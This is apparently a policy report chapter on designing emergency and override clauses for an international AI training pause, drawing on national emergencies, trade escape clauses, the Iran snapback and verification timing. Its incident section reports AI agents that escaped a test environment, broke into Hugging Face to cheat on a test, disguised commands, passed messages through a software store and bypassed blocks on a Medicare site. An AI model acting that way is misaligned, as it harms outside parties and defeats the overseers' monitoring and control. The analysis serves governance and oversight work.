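A few emergencies did lapse, though not always with much effect. An emergency over Russian uranium expired in June 2013, but President Obama had declared another protecting the same property a year earlier. A second emergency over Iran lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late, and Trump then renewed it. No president renewed the swine-flu emergency of 2009 or the one that Trump declared over the electricity grid in 2020. Trump declared a new emergency over the grid on 26 August 2026, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency* (2026).

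### France and the USA PATRIOT Act

In France, requiring legislators to vote on renewing emergency powers, rather than leaving renewal to a president's signature, made less difference than one might expect. President Hollande declared a state of emergency on the night of the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015. It could last only 12 days without Parliament's approval, but Parliament extended it six times, until 1 November 2017. The National Assembly passed the first extension by 551 votes to 6.

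Parliament changed the emergency powers in some of the extensions. In May 2016 it dropped the power to search homes without a judge's order. On 14 July Hollande announced that the emergency would end later that month. That night a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Parliament then restored the searches and extended the emergency by six months.

Much of the emergency regime remained in force after the emergency ended. Johnson points out in *Permanent Emergency* that Parliament had by then copied several of the powers into ordinary law, including powers to restrict people's movements and close places of worship. The main provisions had their own expiry date at the end of 2020, but Parliament postponed it and then made them permanent in 2021.

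The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001, which widened surveillance powers, has a more mixed record. Congress set 16 of its sections to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent in March 2006 and gave the other two a new expiry date. One of these two sections let investigators follow a suspect from phone to phone, and the other let them demand business records. Congress kept extending both, along with a 2004 power to monitor foreign suspects with no known link to a terrorist group.

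In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed that the agency had used the business-records section to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. All three powers lapsed on 1 June 2015 when the Senate missed the deadline. Congress restored them the next day but banned the bulk collection. They lapsed again on 15 March 2020, and Congress did not restore them that year, partly because Trump threatened to veto a compromise.

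The expiry dates gave critics of the surveillance a chance to bargain. But the critics won little until a leak showed how the government was using its powers, and Trump's anger at the FBI for monitoring one of his former campaign advisers was a major reason for the lapse in 2020.

Johnson blames permanent emergencies mainly on constitutional design. Constitutions specify who may declare an emergency and how, but their drafters mostly assume that normal rules will return by themselves. Perez found the same gap in AI governance instruments. This is understandable because drafters worry about being unable to act in the next crisis, and few people lobby for rules on ending an emergency that hasn't begun. But design only partly explains what happened in France, where each emergency period had an end date and legislators repeatedly voted to extend it.

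### From the first day to the last

The clock should start when the declaring body announces the emergency, and the announcement should state the date and hour at which the powers end. A looser rule leaves room for dispute over when they end. Under a 1973 American law, a president who sends troops into hostilities without Congress's approval must normally stop within 60 days of notifying it. Trump gave notice of strikes on Iran on 2 March 2026. When the deadline arrived on 1 May, he wrote that hostilities had "terminated", and his defence secretary argued that an April ceasefire had stopped the clock, although American ships were still blockading Iranian ports (CBS News' *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"* (2026)). In July he notified Congress that military action had restarted (CBS News' *Military action against Iran formally restarted last week, Trump told lawmakers*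 (2026)).

Legislators can manipulate the calendar too. The National Emergencies Act requires Congress to vote within a set number of days on a resolution to end an emergency. In 2025 the House of Representatives adopted rules under which each day over long periods "shall not constitute a calendar day" in counting toward that deadline, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *The House of Representatives Should Not Change Its Rules* (2026). A settlement should forbid any member or organ from suspending the count.

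A short term limits the damage from a false alarm, but it gives members more chances to end the powers by mistake during a real emergency. Suppose an emergency lasts a year, and each renewal vote wrongly fails 5% of the time. With monthly terms there are 11 votes, and the chance that at least one wrongly fails is 1 − 0.95^11, or 43%. With quarterly terms there are three votes, and the chance is 14%. Thirty days is probably right for an override, while powers to contain a model that is still causing harm could last longer.

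Renewal should require evidence gathered since the last decision by someone other than the party that holds the powers. The clause should also state in advance which result would end the emergency. Otherwise, a government can argue for renewal whether the problem worsens or improves, since it can credit any improvement to its powers. In December 2026 the White House extended an emergency over drug trafficking although overdose deaths had fallen by 14%, according to EconoTimes' *White House Extends Global Illicit Drug Trafficking Emergency One Year* (2026).

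The U.S. House of Representatives' *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, would end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it, and would require another vote for each yearly renewal. Representatives Steve Cohen, a Democrat, and Chip Roy, a Republican, reintroduced the bill on 20 August 2026 (Office of Congressman Steve Cohen's *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026)). Legislators could approve some of the requested powers and reject others. This would suit an AI settlement well, because members might accept that a danger exists but still refuse a training run.

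The bill has two weaknesses. An earlier version exempted emergencies that rely solely on the main sanctions law, according to POGO's *Bipartisan Coalition Urges Senate Leadership to Allow a Vote*, and most emergencies now in force involve that law. Also, if an attack or another emergency physically prevents Congress from meeting, the 30 days don't begin until it can meet. The delay is sensible after a real attack, but a president like Yoon, who sent troops to the legislature, could exploit it.

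If Congress refuses approval, the bill also bars the president from declaring another emergency over "the same circumstances" for the rest of the term. Without such a rule, an invoker can let one emergency expire and then declare another, as the AI treaty drafts would allow on day 31. But two parties could easily disagree about whether circumstances are the same. An AI settlement could instead require a second declaration to be based on an event that happened after the first one ended, and treat any other declaration as a renewal.

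When an emergency ends under the existing Act, the powers cease but actions already taken stand, according to the text on govinfo, the US government's publications site. The ARTICLE ONE Act would go further by returning unspent money to its original purpose and terminating contracts made under the emergency powers. An emergency clause for AI would similarly need to list everything the powers had produced.

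### What expiry cannot undo

Ending a power only stops its future use. Some of its effects end immediately, some take months to reverse, and some are permanent.

| Emergency measure | What ends on expiry | What remains | Safer form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting a training run | The halt, since a saved run can resume | Lost weeks | None needed |
| Extra inspections or surveillance | Access to sites and records | Copied data and trade secrets | Sealed data, with a date for deletion |
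| Seizing chips | Custody of the chips | Lost computing time | Return in working order |
| Destroying chips | Nothing | The loss, until the owner gets replacements | Seizure or disconnection |
| Training above the limit | Permission to train | The model and what its makers learned | Joint custody from the first day |
| Releasing a model's weights | Nothing | Copies anywhere in the world | Supervised access without release |

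The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. An emergency clause should never permit their public release, because no later vote could recall the copies. The clause should also require a separate decision before anyone destroys chips.

Data is nearly as hard to take back. When the NSA's bulk collection of phone records ended in November 2015, the agency still had to keep the old records because of pending lawsuits over them. An AI settlement would face the same conflict between deleting data and preserving it, because inspectors' data may be evidence of abuse. A neutral body could hold a sealed copy until any inquiry ended.

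The members can either delete a model trained under an override or keep it in joint custody. Under joint custody, they would encrypt the weights and split the key into, say, five shares, any four of which could unlock the model. No single member could then open the model alone or stop the others from opening it if the danger returned.

Neither method works if somebody has already made a copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Inspectors can watch an operator wipe a disk, but they cannot prove that it held the only copy. Custody therefore has to begin before training, in a data centre where several members control the storage and outgoing connections. Deletion is probably better once the danger has passed, because a sealed model is still worth stealing. But it should wait until reviewers have tested whether the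 model matched its owner's stated purpose.

### A 60-day override

Suppose a pause limits training runs to 10^24 FLOP. A criminal group is using an AI model to break into hospital computer systems, and the declaring body gives one member 60 days to train and use a defensive model of up to 10^25 FLOP. The training run takes 30 days on about 7,800 H100 chips. The member spends the other 30 days using the model to find and repair flaws in hospital software.

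On day 61 the limit returns to 10^24, and the member may not continue the run or use the model. The chips go back to ordinary work, but the member still has any it bought for the run. The repairs also remain, as everyone intended.

The model also remains unless the members seal or delete it, as does all of its output. The owner could have used it to produce training material for a smaller model, and a run of 10^24 on that material would be lawful on day 61. Inspectors should therefore seal the model's output as well, except for the repairs. They cannot seal what the engineers learned about training at that scale, and rivals that began preparing their own runs in response might continue.

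A saved model also makes the next override more valuable. If the member gets two more overrides of the same size, it can keep training the same model and bring the total to 3 × 10^25 operations. That is thirty times the normal limit, although no single override allowed more than ten times the limit. The ceiling should therefore apply to all the computing ever used to train a model.

If the member needs five weeks to get its chips ready, the run will be only about five-sixths complete on day 60. Its owner will then argue that stopping would waste the whole effort. The members can weaken that argument by granting an override only after they receive proof that the run can finish in time.

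### Which rule comes back

When the PATRIOT Act's two remaining sections lapsed in 2020, the surveillance provisions they had amended reverted to their wording of 25 October 2001, the day before the Act became law. An AI settlement should similarly let an override suspend the training limit but not replace it, so that the limit returns without a vote when the override expires.

This default can favour the member that used the override, even though it looks neutral. That member now has a model trained with ten times the computing power allowed to the others, and the returning pause stops them from catching up. The other members would have good reason to demand their own overrides or abandon the pause. Sealing the model removes much of this advantage, so its custody matters almost as much as the expiry date to the settlement's survival.

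Under the opposite default, as in Finke's fixed term, the pause itself ends unless members renew it. This favours the states and companies with the most chips. Members that are behind, or that most fear advanced AI, would want the pause to continue. Their opponents can reasonably reply that a pause with no end date may outlast its purpose and leave the enforcer in charge indefinitely.

The drafters could let the training limit and ordinary inspections continue until members voted to change them, while overrides and the enforcer's extra powers would end unless members voted to extend them. Members who wanted to end the pause would then have to openly persuade the others at a scheduled review.

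### Waiting and routine renewal

One fair objection to a fixed term is that everyone knows how long they have to wait. A developer facing 30 days of extra inspections might spend 20 of them disputing the inspectors' credentials. The clause could extend the term by a day for each day of obstruction, up to a maximum. The declaring body should decide what counts as obstruction, because an enforcer that could extend its own powers would have little reason to let them expire.

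The American record supports the second objection, that renewal becomes a habit. Requiring a vote may not change much. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2019), the Congressional Budget Office expected Congress to approve most emergencies under an earlier version of the ARTICLE ONE Act, though it thought they might be fewer or shorter.

A stronger remedy is to make each renewal harder than the last. South Africa's constitution lets a simple majority of the National Assembly approve the first extension of an emergency but requires 60% for any later one. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) raising the required share to 60%, then 70%, then 80%. On a 15-member council, those thresholds would be 9, 11 and 12 votes, so at the 80% threshold four members could end an emergency by refusing to renew it.

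Four members might end an override during a real emergency. This risk seems acceptable, since a long-lasting danger calls for a new training limit anyway. The same rule would be a poor one for powers to contain a model that is still attacking hospitals. A simple majority should be able to renew those powers for as long as the attacks continue.

Strict expiry may also tempt governments to act without declaring an emergency. An International Law Association report on the past three decades found that states have taken emergency measures both with and without a formal declaration. A member that expects to lose the vote on day 60 might keep training anyway, but inspectors could then report a breach without judging whether the emergency was still real.

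## Making false invocation costly

A fixed term limits what a member can gain from inventing an emergency, but a member may still find it worthwhile to lie if it can train a model in 30 days. Drafters can reduce this incentive by requiring members to give something up when they use the crisis clause.

### How high the price should be

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models two countries that have agreed to keep trade barriers low. In each period, firms press their government for protection, and neither government can predict how hard they will press in future. A government can keep its promise, break it, or use an escape clause, which lets it raise barriers for one period if it visibly pays a penalty *k*. If it raises barriers without paying, cooperation ends for good.

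Let *k* be the penalty for using the clause and *K* the largest penalty a government would accept to stay in the agreement, say 50. If *k* is 2, the government uses the clause whenever it would gain more than 2 from higher barriers, which may be most of the time. If *k* is 20, it uses the clause only under heavy pressure, then accepts the penalty and returns to the agreement. If *k* is 60, it never uses the clause, and once the gain from higher barriers reaches, say, 70, it leaves the agreement for good. The penalty should therefore be high enough to discourage routine use but lower than *K*.

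A government pays this penalty because the other government would otherwise stop cooperating, so nobody has to collect it by force. The institution only needs to confirm the payment and tell everyone.

In an AI settlement, the charge for invoking the clause also has to cancel the invoker's private gain. In the earlier example, an honest body acts when the probability of an emergency exceeds 4.8%, while an invoker with a private gain of 3 acts at 1.9%. A charge of 3 for every use raises the self-interested invoker's threshold back to 4.8%. But the charge also applies to an honest invoker, raising its threshold to 7.6%. A charge of 20 would raise the honest invoker's threshold to nearly 24%, and it would miss many real emergencies.

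It makes more sense to penalise dishonesty, such as forging evidence or withholding reassuring evidence, than to penalise false alarms. A penalty for false alarms alone would barely help, because an honest party that acts on a 5% chance of an emergency is wrong 19 times in 20. If reviewers catch a quarter of dishonest invocations, the penalty must be four times the private gain, or 12 in this example. An honest party would be penalised only if the reviewers made a mistake.

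A penalty can also influence decisions without anyone incurring it. *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann, 1992) models a government that appoints a strict central banker but incurs a penalty for dismissing the banker. In ordinary times, the penalty deters dismissal. When an extreme shock makes dismissal worthwhile despite the penalty, the banker gives in before the government acts. Experts who judge AI emergencies might similarly approve an override if they knew that the members were willing to accept a penalty to overrule them. But if one member could overrule them with only a small penalty, the experts would probably give in all the time.

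These models fit AI only partly. A country can lower its trade barriers again after an escape, whereas an override leaves a trained model behind. Rosendorff and Milner note that most arms-control treaties have no temporary escape clause, only a right to withdraw. They suggest this is because leaders face fewer sudden domestic demands over weapons than over trade. Another reason may be that a country cannot easily give up what it learns from a few months of weapons testing. With AI, companies would lobby hard for overrides, and the results would last.

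### Ways to charge it

The safeguard clause in the GATT, Article XIX, was probably too burdensome to use. A country could protect an industry that imports had seriously injured, but the exporting countries could demand compensation or raise equivalent barriers. According to Rosendorff and Milner, countries invoked the clause only 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but invoked the anti-dumping clause, which required no compensation, more than two thousand times after 1970. They also pressed exporters to limit their sales "voluntarily". The WTO's founding agreements banned those limits and made safeguards easier to use by suspending compensation and retaliation for a safeguard's first three years.

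If overrides carried a high price, members would similarly turn to any cheaper route. Under the annotated AI treaty, they could, at no cost, press the Director-General to raise the training limit for everyone for thirty days.

A member that falsely invokes the emergency clause could forfeit computing time, since money would be poor compensation to its rivals for a lead in AI. If it used 7,800 chips for 30 days, it might have to switch them off for the next 60. The other members should take a deposit beforehand, because a member with a new and powerful model has less reason to accept a penalty afterwards.

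Limiting how often a member can use the clause also discourages false invocation. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) considers governments that alone know how much pressure they are under. A limit gives them a reason not to exaggerate that pressure, because a government that uses its permission today will lack it later. Under WTO rules, a country that ends a safeguard must normally wait at least two years before protecting the same product again. An AI settlement could allow each member one override every five years, although a second real emergency might come sooner.

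Members could also take away the votes of a state that had lied. This penalty works best when it requires little discretion. Under the UN Charter, a state that owes two years of contributions loses its vote in the General Assembly, unless the Assembly finds that it fell behind for reasons beyond its control. The EU, by contrast, can suspend a member's votes only after all the other members agree that it has seriously and persistently violated the EU's values. When EU institutions opened that procedure against Poland in 2017 and Hungary in 2018, each country promised to protect the other.

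Personal liability targets the officials who make the claim. American law requires the heads of listed companies to certify their financial reports, and they can go to prison if they knowingly certify a false one. A settlement could require a named official to certify that the evidence file includes all known evidence against the claim. This might have discouraged the omissions over the Gulf of Tonkin and Iraq. But a government can protect its officials, and, as in Yoon's case, courts may hold a leader accountable only after he has lost power. Fear of prison might also make a leader less willing to give up emergency powers.

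Matching relief would let every other member do whatever the invoker does. This would remove the invoker's lead, which may be most of what the invoker wanted. But if one member trained a model at ten times the limit and four others followed, there would be five dangerous models instead of one. Giving all members supervised access to a single model would remove much of that lead with less risk.

### The Iran snapback

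The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had an automatic penalty. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Normally, the UN Security Council would have had to vote to restore its sanctions, and Russia or China could have vetoed the resolution. Under Resolution 2231, any state in the agreement could instead notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance", and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to continue the relief. Vetoing that resolution would let the sanctions return, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to prevent it.

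Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025, less than two months before the power expired. They cited Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium and its restrictions on inspectors. Iran had been exceeding the agreed limits since 2019, the year after the United States abandoned the agreement.

On 19 September, a resolution to continue the relief received four of the nine votes it needed. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions by six months also received four votes. The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September, New York time, and the EU restored its own measures two days later.

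Russia and China called the process invalid, arguing that the Europeans had failed to honour their own commitments and had skipped the agreement's procedure for resolving disputes. On 18 October, they joined Iran in declaring that Resolution 2231 had expired. The default had formally restored the sanctions, but it could not compel Russia and China, both permanent members of the Council, to apply them.

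The snapback did not restore the inspections either. In November, Iran ended a recent arrangement with the IAEA after the agency's board demanded information about Iran's uranium. By early March 2026 the United States was bombing Iran. The sanctions are unlikely to have been the main cause, because Israel and the United States had already bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, before the snapback.

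The Iran nuclear deal's snapback mechanism had little protection against false claims, because the accuser needed only to believe that Iran was in breach. The main deterrent was Iran's statement that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop complying. An accuser that valued Iran's compliance could therefore carry out the threat of sanctions only once.

An AI settlement could use the same default to end an override early. The training limit would return unless members voted to continue the exemption. The deadline would need to be much shorter, since a 30-day training run would finish before a 30-day notice took effect. A rival could also abuse the mechanism to stop a genuine defence, so the rival's notice should at least include evidence that others could check.

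### Court review after the money is spent

American courts reviewed a different kind of emergency measure in 2025 and 2026. President Trump had declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. He changed the tariffs often, raising one on Chinese goods from 34% to 84% in April 2025 and to 125% the next day.

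In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the Act does not authorise any tariffs. It lets a president "regulate" imports, but the majority found that this does not include the power to tax them. The Court did not decide whether drug trafficking or trade deficits were real emergencies.

Chief Justice Roberts discussed the danger of abuse in a part of his opinion that only two other justices joined. He noted the government's position that nobody could review the declaration, and repeated a 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". But the emergency declarations stayed in force. After the ruling, Trump dropped tariffs on countries that supplied oil to Cuba but kept the emergency he had declared over Cuba, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*.

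By contrast, the WTO panels examined whether an emergency existed and mostly left the response to the state. Reviewing the powers used is easier than reviewing the emergency, because judges can compare a measure with the text without seeing secret evidence. This is another reason to set a ceiling on overrides in advance. A court could then stop a run that exceeded the ceiling even if it knew nothing about the alleged threat.

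The tariffs stayed in force while the government appealed, and customs officials had collected more than $200 billion by the time of the ruling, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Media Roundup*. The justices gave no guidance on refunds, leaving the question to the Court of International Trade, as Reed Smith's *SCOTUS strikes down IEEPA tariffs, leaves refund question open* explains.

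Even full refunds would not reach everyone who paid. Refunds go to the importer, who pays the duty, but shoppers had borne 22% of tariff costs by June 2025, according to the Leadership Now Project. The threat of repayment also deters a government less if the officials who imposed the measure don't pay it themselves. For AI, the nearest equivalent to a refund is deleting the model, but the owner would still keep whatever knowledge it had gained.

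### Shared control of AI chips

Preventing a false override would be better than punishing one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes "multiparty control", in which AI chips begin a large training run only after every party has approved it with a cryptographic signature. A member that wanted an override would need the others' signatures as well as their votes.

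If every member had to sign, a single rival could block an honest request. Suppose there are five members, and each independently signs 80% of honest requests and 20% of false ones. If all five must sign, almost no false requests succeed, but only 33% of honest ones do. If three signatures are enough, 94% of honest requests succeed, but so do about 6% of false ones. Real members would sign in blocs, so the actual figures would be worse.

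The signatories also need to know what they are approving. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that checking a planned run may be difficult without substantial access to the developer's algorithms. In June 2025, it rated this kind of approval as moderately feasible and two to five years away, or between mid-2027 and mid-2030.

One design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposed sealing each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks what the chip does and can enforce rules. The design would have to be open to inspection by all parties and still withstand attacks by governments. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) noted that flexHEGs did not yet exist and that nobody could say when they would be ready.

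Some of the components are already in use. Nvidia's H100 can check that its built-in software is genuine and prove this to an outsider, according to the survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026). But the survey also cites an assessment that remote enforcement through hardware is "highly speculative" and "unproven". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) doubts that the security features of current or next-generation AI chips will be robust, and warns that fixing a flaw could mean replacing millions of chips.

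Shared control was therefore not ready to enforce a settlement in 2026. New chips alone would not solve the problem, because a member could still use old ones that need no signature. Until the members had located and locked up the old chips, they would have to rely on inspectors and joint custody of data centres.

### When the strongest party ignores the clause

All these penalties assume that somebody can impose them. Finke contrasts a settlement in which members hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure with one in which they do not. He assumes the second, more pessimistic case, in which little besides reputation would bind a great power to its promise. The plan from Scher and colleagues relies on sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of forbidden projects. The United States and China could probably use these against most other countries, but each could be seriously restrained only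 by the other.

The political scientist Barry Weingast offered a partial answer in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997). In his model, a ruler can abuse one group as long as the other does not resist, but loses power if both do. Each group hesitates because resisting alone would fail and leave it worse off. A constitution helps by publicly defining which acts both groups should resist.

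The same reasoning applies to members facing a false override. Suppose imposing sanctions costs each of two members 2 and brings each a benefit of 5 if both take part. A member should join only if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that the other will. If the evidence is unclear and each puts that chance at 30%, neither joins, but both join if a clear breach raises it to 60%.

Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, similarly describes an institution as a public "line in the sand" that lets people coordinate punishment. She adds that large audiences can coordinate only on simple lines, because most people don't follow the details. A rule like "no training above 10^25 FLOP" would therefore work better than "no disproportionate response".

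Weingast's main historical example is England's Glorious Revolution. The Tories had tolerated the Crown's attacks on their Whig rivals until James II turned on the Tories too. Both parties then united against him, with help from a Dutch army, and wrote down which royal acts they would not accept. The written limits probably helped to restrain later monarchs, but they cannot explain why the parties united.

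In August 2020, the United States tried to use the snapback to restore UN sanctions on Iran. Only a participant in the nuclear agreement could do that, and the United States had publicly ended its participation in 2018. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members opposed the move, and most governments treated the sanctions as still lifted. This supports Weingast's argument, because close American allies could all point to the same simple fact. But American sanctions outside the UN had already driven many companies out of Iran, so the objections made little difference to Iran's economy.

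Steel tariffs provide evidence for both sides. President Bush imposed them in 2002 under the safeguard rules, and the WTO's appeal judges ruled against him in November 2003. The EU prepared to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American exports, and Bush lifted the tariffs that December. When WTO panels ruled against later American steel tariffs in 2022, the United States kept them and appealed to the WTO's appeals body, which had no judges left to hear the case. The other countries had a final ruling to unite behind and a lawful penalty ready to impose in 2003, but they had neither in 2022 because the United States had disabled the appeals system.

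The invasion of Iraq counts against Weingast's argument, since even a clear line in Resolution 1441 would probably not have stopped the United States.

For AI, smaller states could have more leverage than they had over Iraq. One Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. If suppliers agreed in advance to stop deliveries after a false override, even the United States would have something to lose. But the Netherlands and Taiwan both depend on American military protection, and stopping deliveries would not halt a training run on chips the invoker already owned.

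## Fast AI progress and the time that verification takes

Inspections, second opinions and votes all take time, and an AI system may do its damage before they finish. The delay between an event and a response has four parts:

- Detection: noticing that something is wrong.
- Attribution: finding out who or what caused it.
- Deliberation: deciding what to do.
- Action: carrying out the decision.

The parts can overlap or change order, since a company can shut out an intruder before identifying them. Two incidents that OpenAI caused in the summer of 2026 are documented well enough to give rough figures for each part.

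### Nine days and eighty-four days

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models, running as agents, reached the internet from a test environment that should have contained them. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, looking for ways to cheat on the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, states that the company still did not know which model had carried it out. OpenAI didn't know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

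Two days later, an alert led OpenAI to investigate a break-in on its own systems. It found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. OpenAI realised it was responsible for the attack when it reported the credentials on 20 July and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them because of the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

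According to OpenAI's technical report, almost eight days passed between agents' first command on a Hugging Face server and the alert of 19 July. Attribution took about another day. But OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the scan to the right test and found that agents were using a software store as a message board, but mistakenly advised that the test could continue.

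The response was also slow. On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the tests. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, and took control of the machine running their test environment. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved on 25 July.

An independent review took longer still. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August, and they published their findings on 26 August. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents they called "often-unreliable". They had to return twice, partly because the first sets of data were incomplete. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent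 had disguised at least one of its commands.

The Medicare breach went unnoticed for much longer. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got around the blocks on a statistics website belonging to Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The agent opened non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

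OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, 55 days after it happened, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, and attributed those 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*). The email went to a public mailbox that attracted hoaxes and that staff checked once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Staff saw the email on a Friday afternoon, confirmed the flaw the following Tuesday and took the website offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach four days later, on Saturday.

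A 72-hour reporting rule like New York's would have cut the 29 days to three, if it had covered this incident. It could not have shortened the 55 days, because a company cannot report an incident it hasn't found. Attribution was easy only because OpenAI emailed to admit responsibility, which a state secretly breaking a pause would not do. The agency had good reason to check an unexpected message from a stranger. A settlement could avoid that delay with a contact line that known officials staff day and night.

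### What a delay costs

While investigators check a claim, other developers may keep improving their models. If some measure of capability doubles every *d* days, then over a delay of *t* days it grows by this factor:

growth = 2^(*t*/*d*)

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the length of tasks AI models can complete had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic later put the doubling time at about four months. The one-week column below is hypothetical.

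| Delay | Doubling every four months | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 1.02 times | 1.02 times | 1.35 times |
| 30 days | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 19.5 times |
| 90 days | 1.7 times | 2 times | About 7,400 times |

At recent rates, capability grows almost not at all during a three-day check, and grows a lot, though perhaps tolerably, during a three-month one. Drafters can also use the formula to set a deadline. Growth during a check stays below 10% if the check finishes within *d* × log₂(1.1) days, where *d* is the doubling time in days. That is about 17 days if capability doubles every four months, but only 23 hours if it doubles every week.

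These doubling times measure the length of tasks that models can complete, and a model that can complete tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. The danger might barely change through several doublings and then jump when models become able to escape from a test environment. A developer that has halted its training stops contributing to the growth, so an early halt makes a slow check less risky, unless somebody outside the settlement keeps training.

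The doubling time hardly matters once a model has escaped control. OpenAI's agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to administrator control across several clusters in under 13 hours. A settlement therefore has to cope with how fast existing models act as well as how fast new ones improve.

Researchers disagree about whether doubling times could fall close to a week. Those who think they could argue that AI systems able to do all the work of AI research would improve their own software, which would let them do still more research. This loop speeds up if each doubling of research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) gave such a loop about a 60% chance of producing more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of producing more than ten. If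 today's doubling time is four months, making ten years of progress in one year would mean an average doubling time of about 12 days.

The main counterargument is that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips, which AI researchers cannot multiply by improving software. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested this with data from four AI companies. Extra researchers could make up for a shortage of chips in one of their models, but not in another that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments. The data were too limited to show which model was right.

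In September 2026 more than 20 researchers wrote that tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years*. Even if AI does so by then, that would not prove that progress will keep accelerating. Weekly doubling seems unlikely soon, but still too likely for drafters to ignore.

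### Three nuclear false alarms

Nuclear forces have had to respond to warnings even faster, since an intercontinental missile arrives in about 30 minutes. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air-defence command showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not aboard. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and ended the alert within minutes.

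On 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent computer chip made American screens show incoming missiles in numbers that kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines, but the sensors again showed nothing. The fault came back three days later.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, was far from certain but reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve many more than five missiles. The satellites had probably detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

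The American alarms ended safely because officers could check separate sensors and crews that had started their engines could switch them off again. Even so, the Soviet Union might have interpreted aircraft leaving their bases as preparation for an attack. Petrov had no second source to settle the question in time, and another officer might have passed the warning up as genuine. These cases also make the system look safer than it was, because the only false alarms available to study are those that did not end in nuclear war.

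In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted 147 such warnings in 18 months that officers had to evaluate as possible attacks. Allowing retaliation on the first warning would have been disastrous, but only requiring officers to look harder did little harm.

An AI emergency is easier to handle than a missile warning in one respect, because parties that fear an AI system can usually start with a halt, which they can later lift. A country that fears losing its missiles on the ground feels pressure to launch them, and it cannot undo a launch. But if the planned response to an unconfirmed report of a rival's secret training is to start a training race, the report is more like the warnings of 1979 and 1983.

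### A two-stage clause, hour by hour

A crisis clause can allow a provisional measure at once and leave a separate body to decide whether it should continue. One possible timetable is:

- Hour 0. A company, an inspector or a member state sends an alert, with the raw data, to a duty desk that works day and night.
- By hour 1. The developer rules out a real problem or pauses the activity. OpenAI adopted a similar rule after the attack: staff should pause if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. If the developer refuses, the duty officer orders the pause.
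- By hour 6. The officer tells all members what the order covers and the exact hour at which it ends. The order may cover only reversible acts, such as saving and pausing a training run, disconnecting a model, locking its weights and preserving logs. It may not permit an override, the destruction of chips or an attack.
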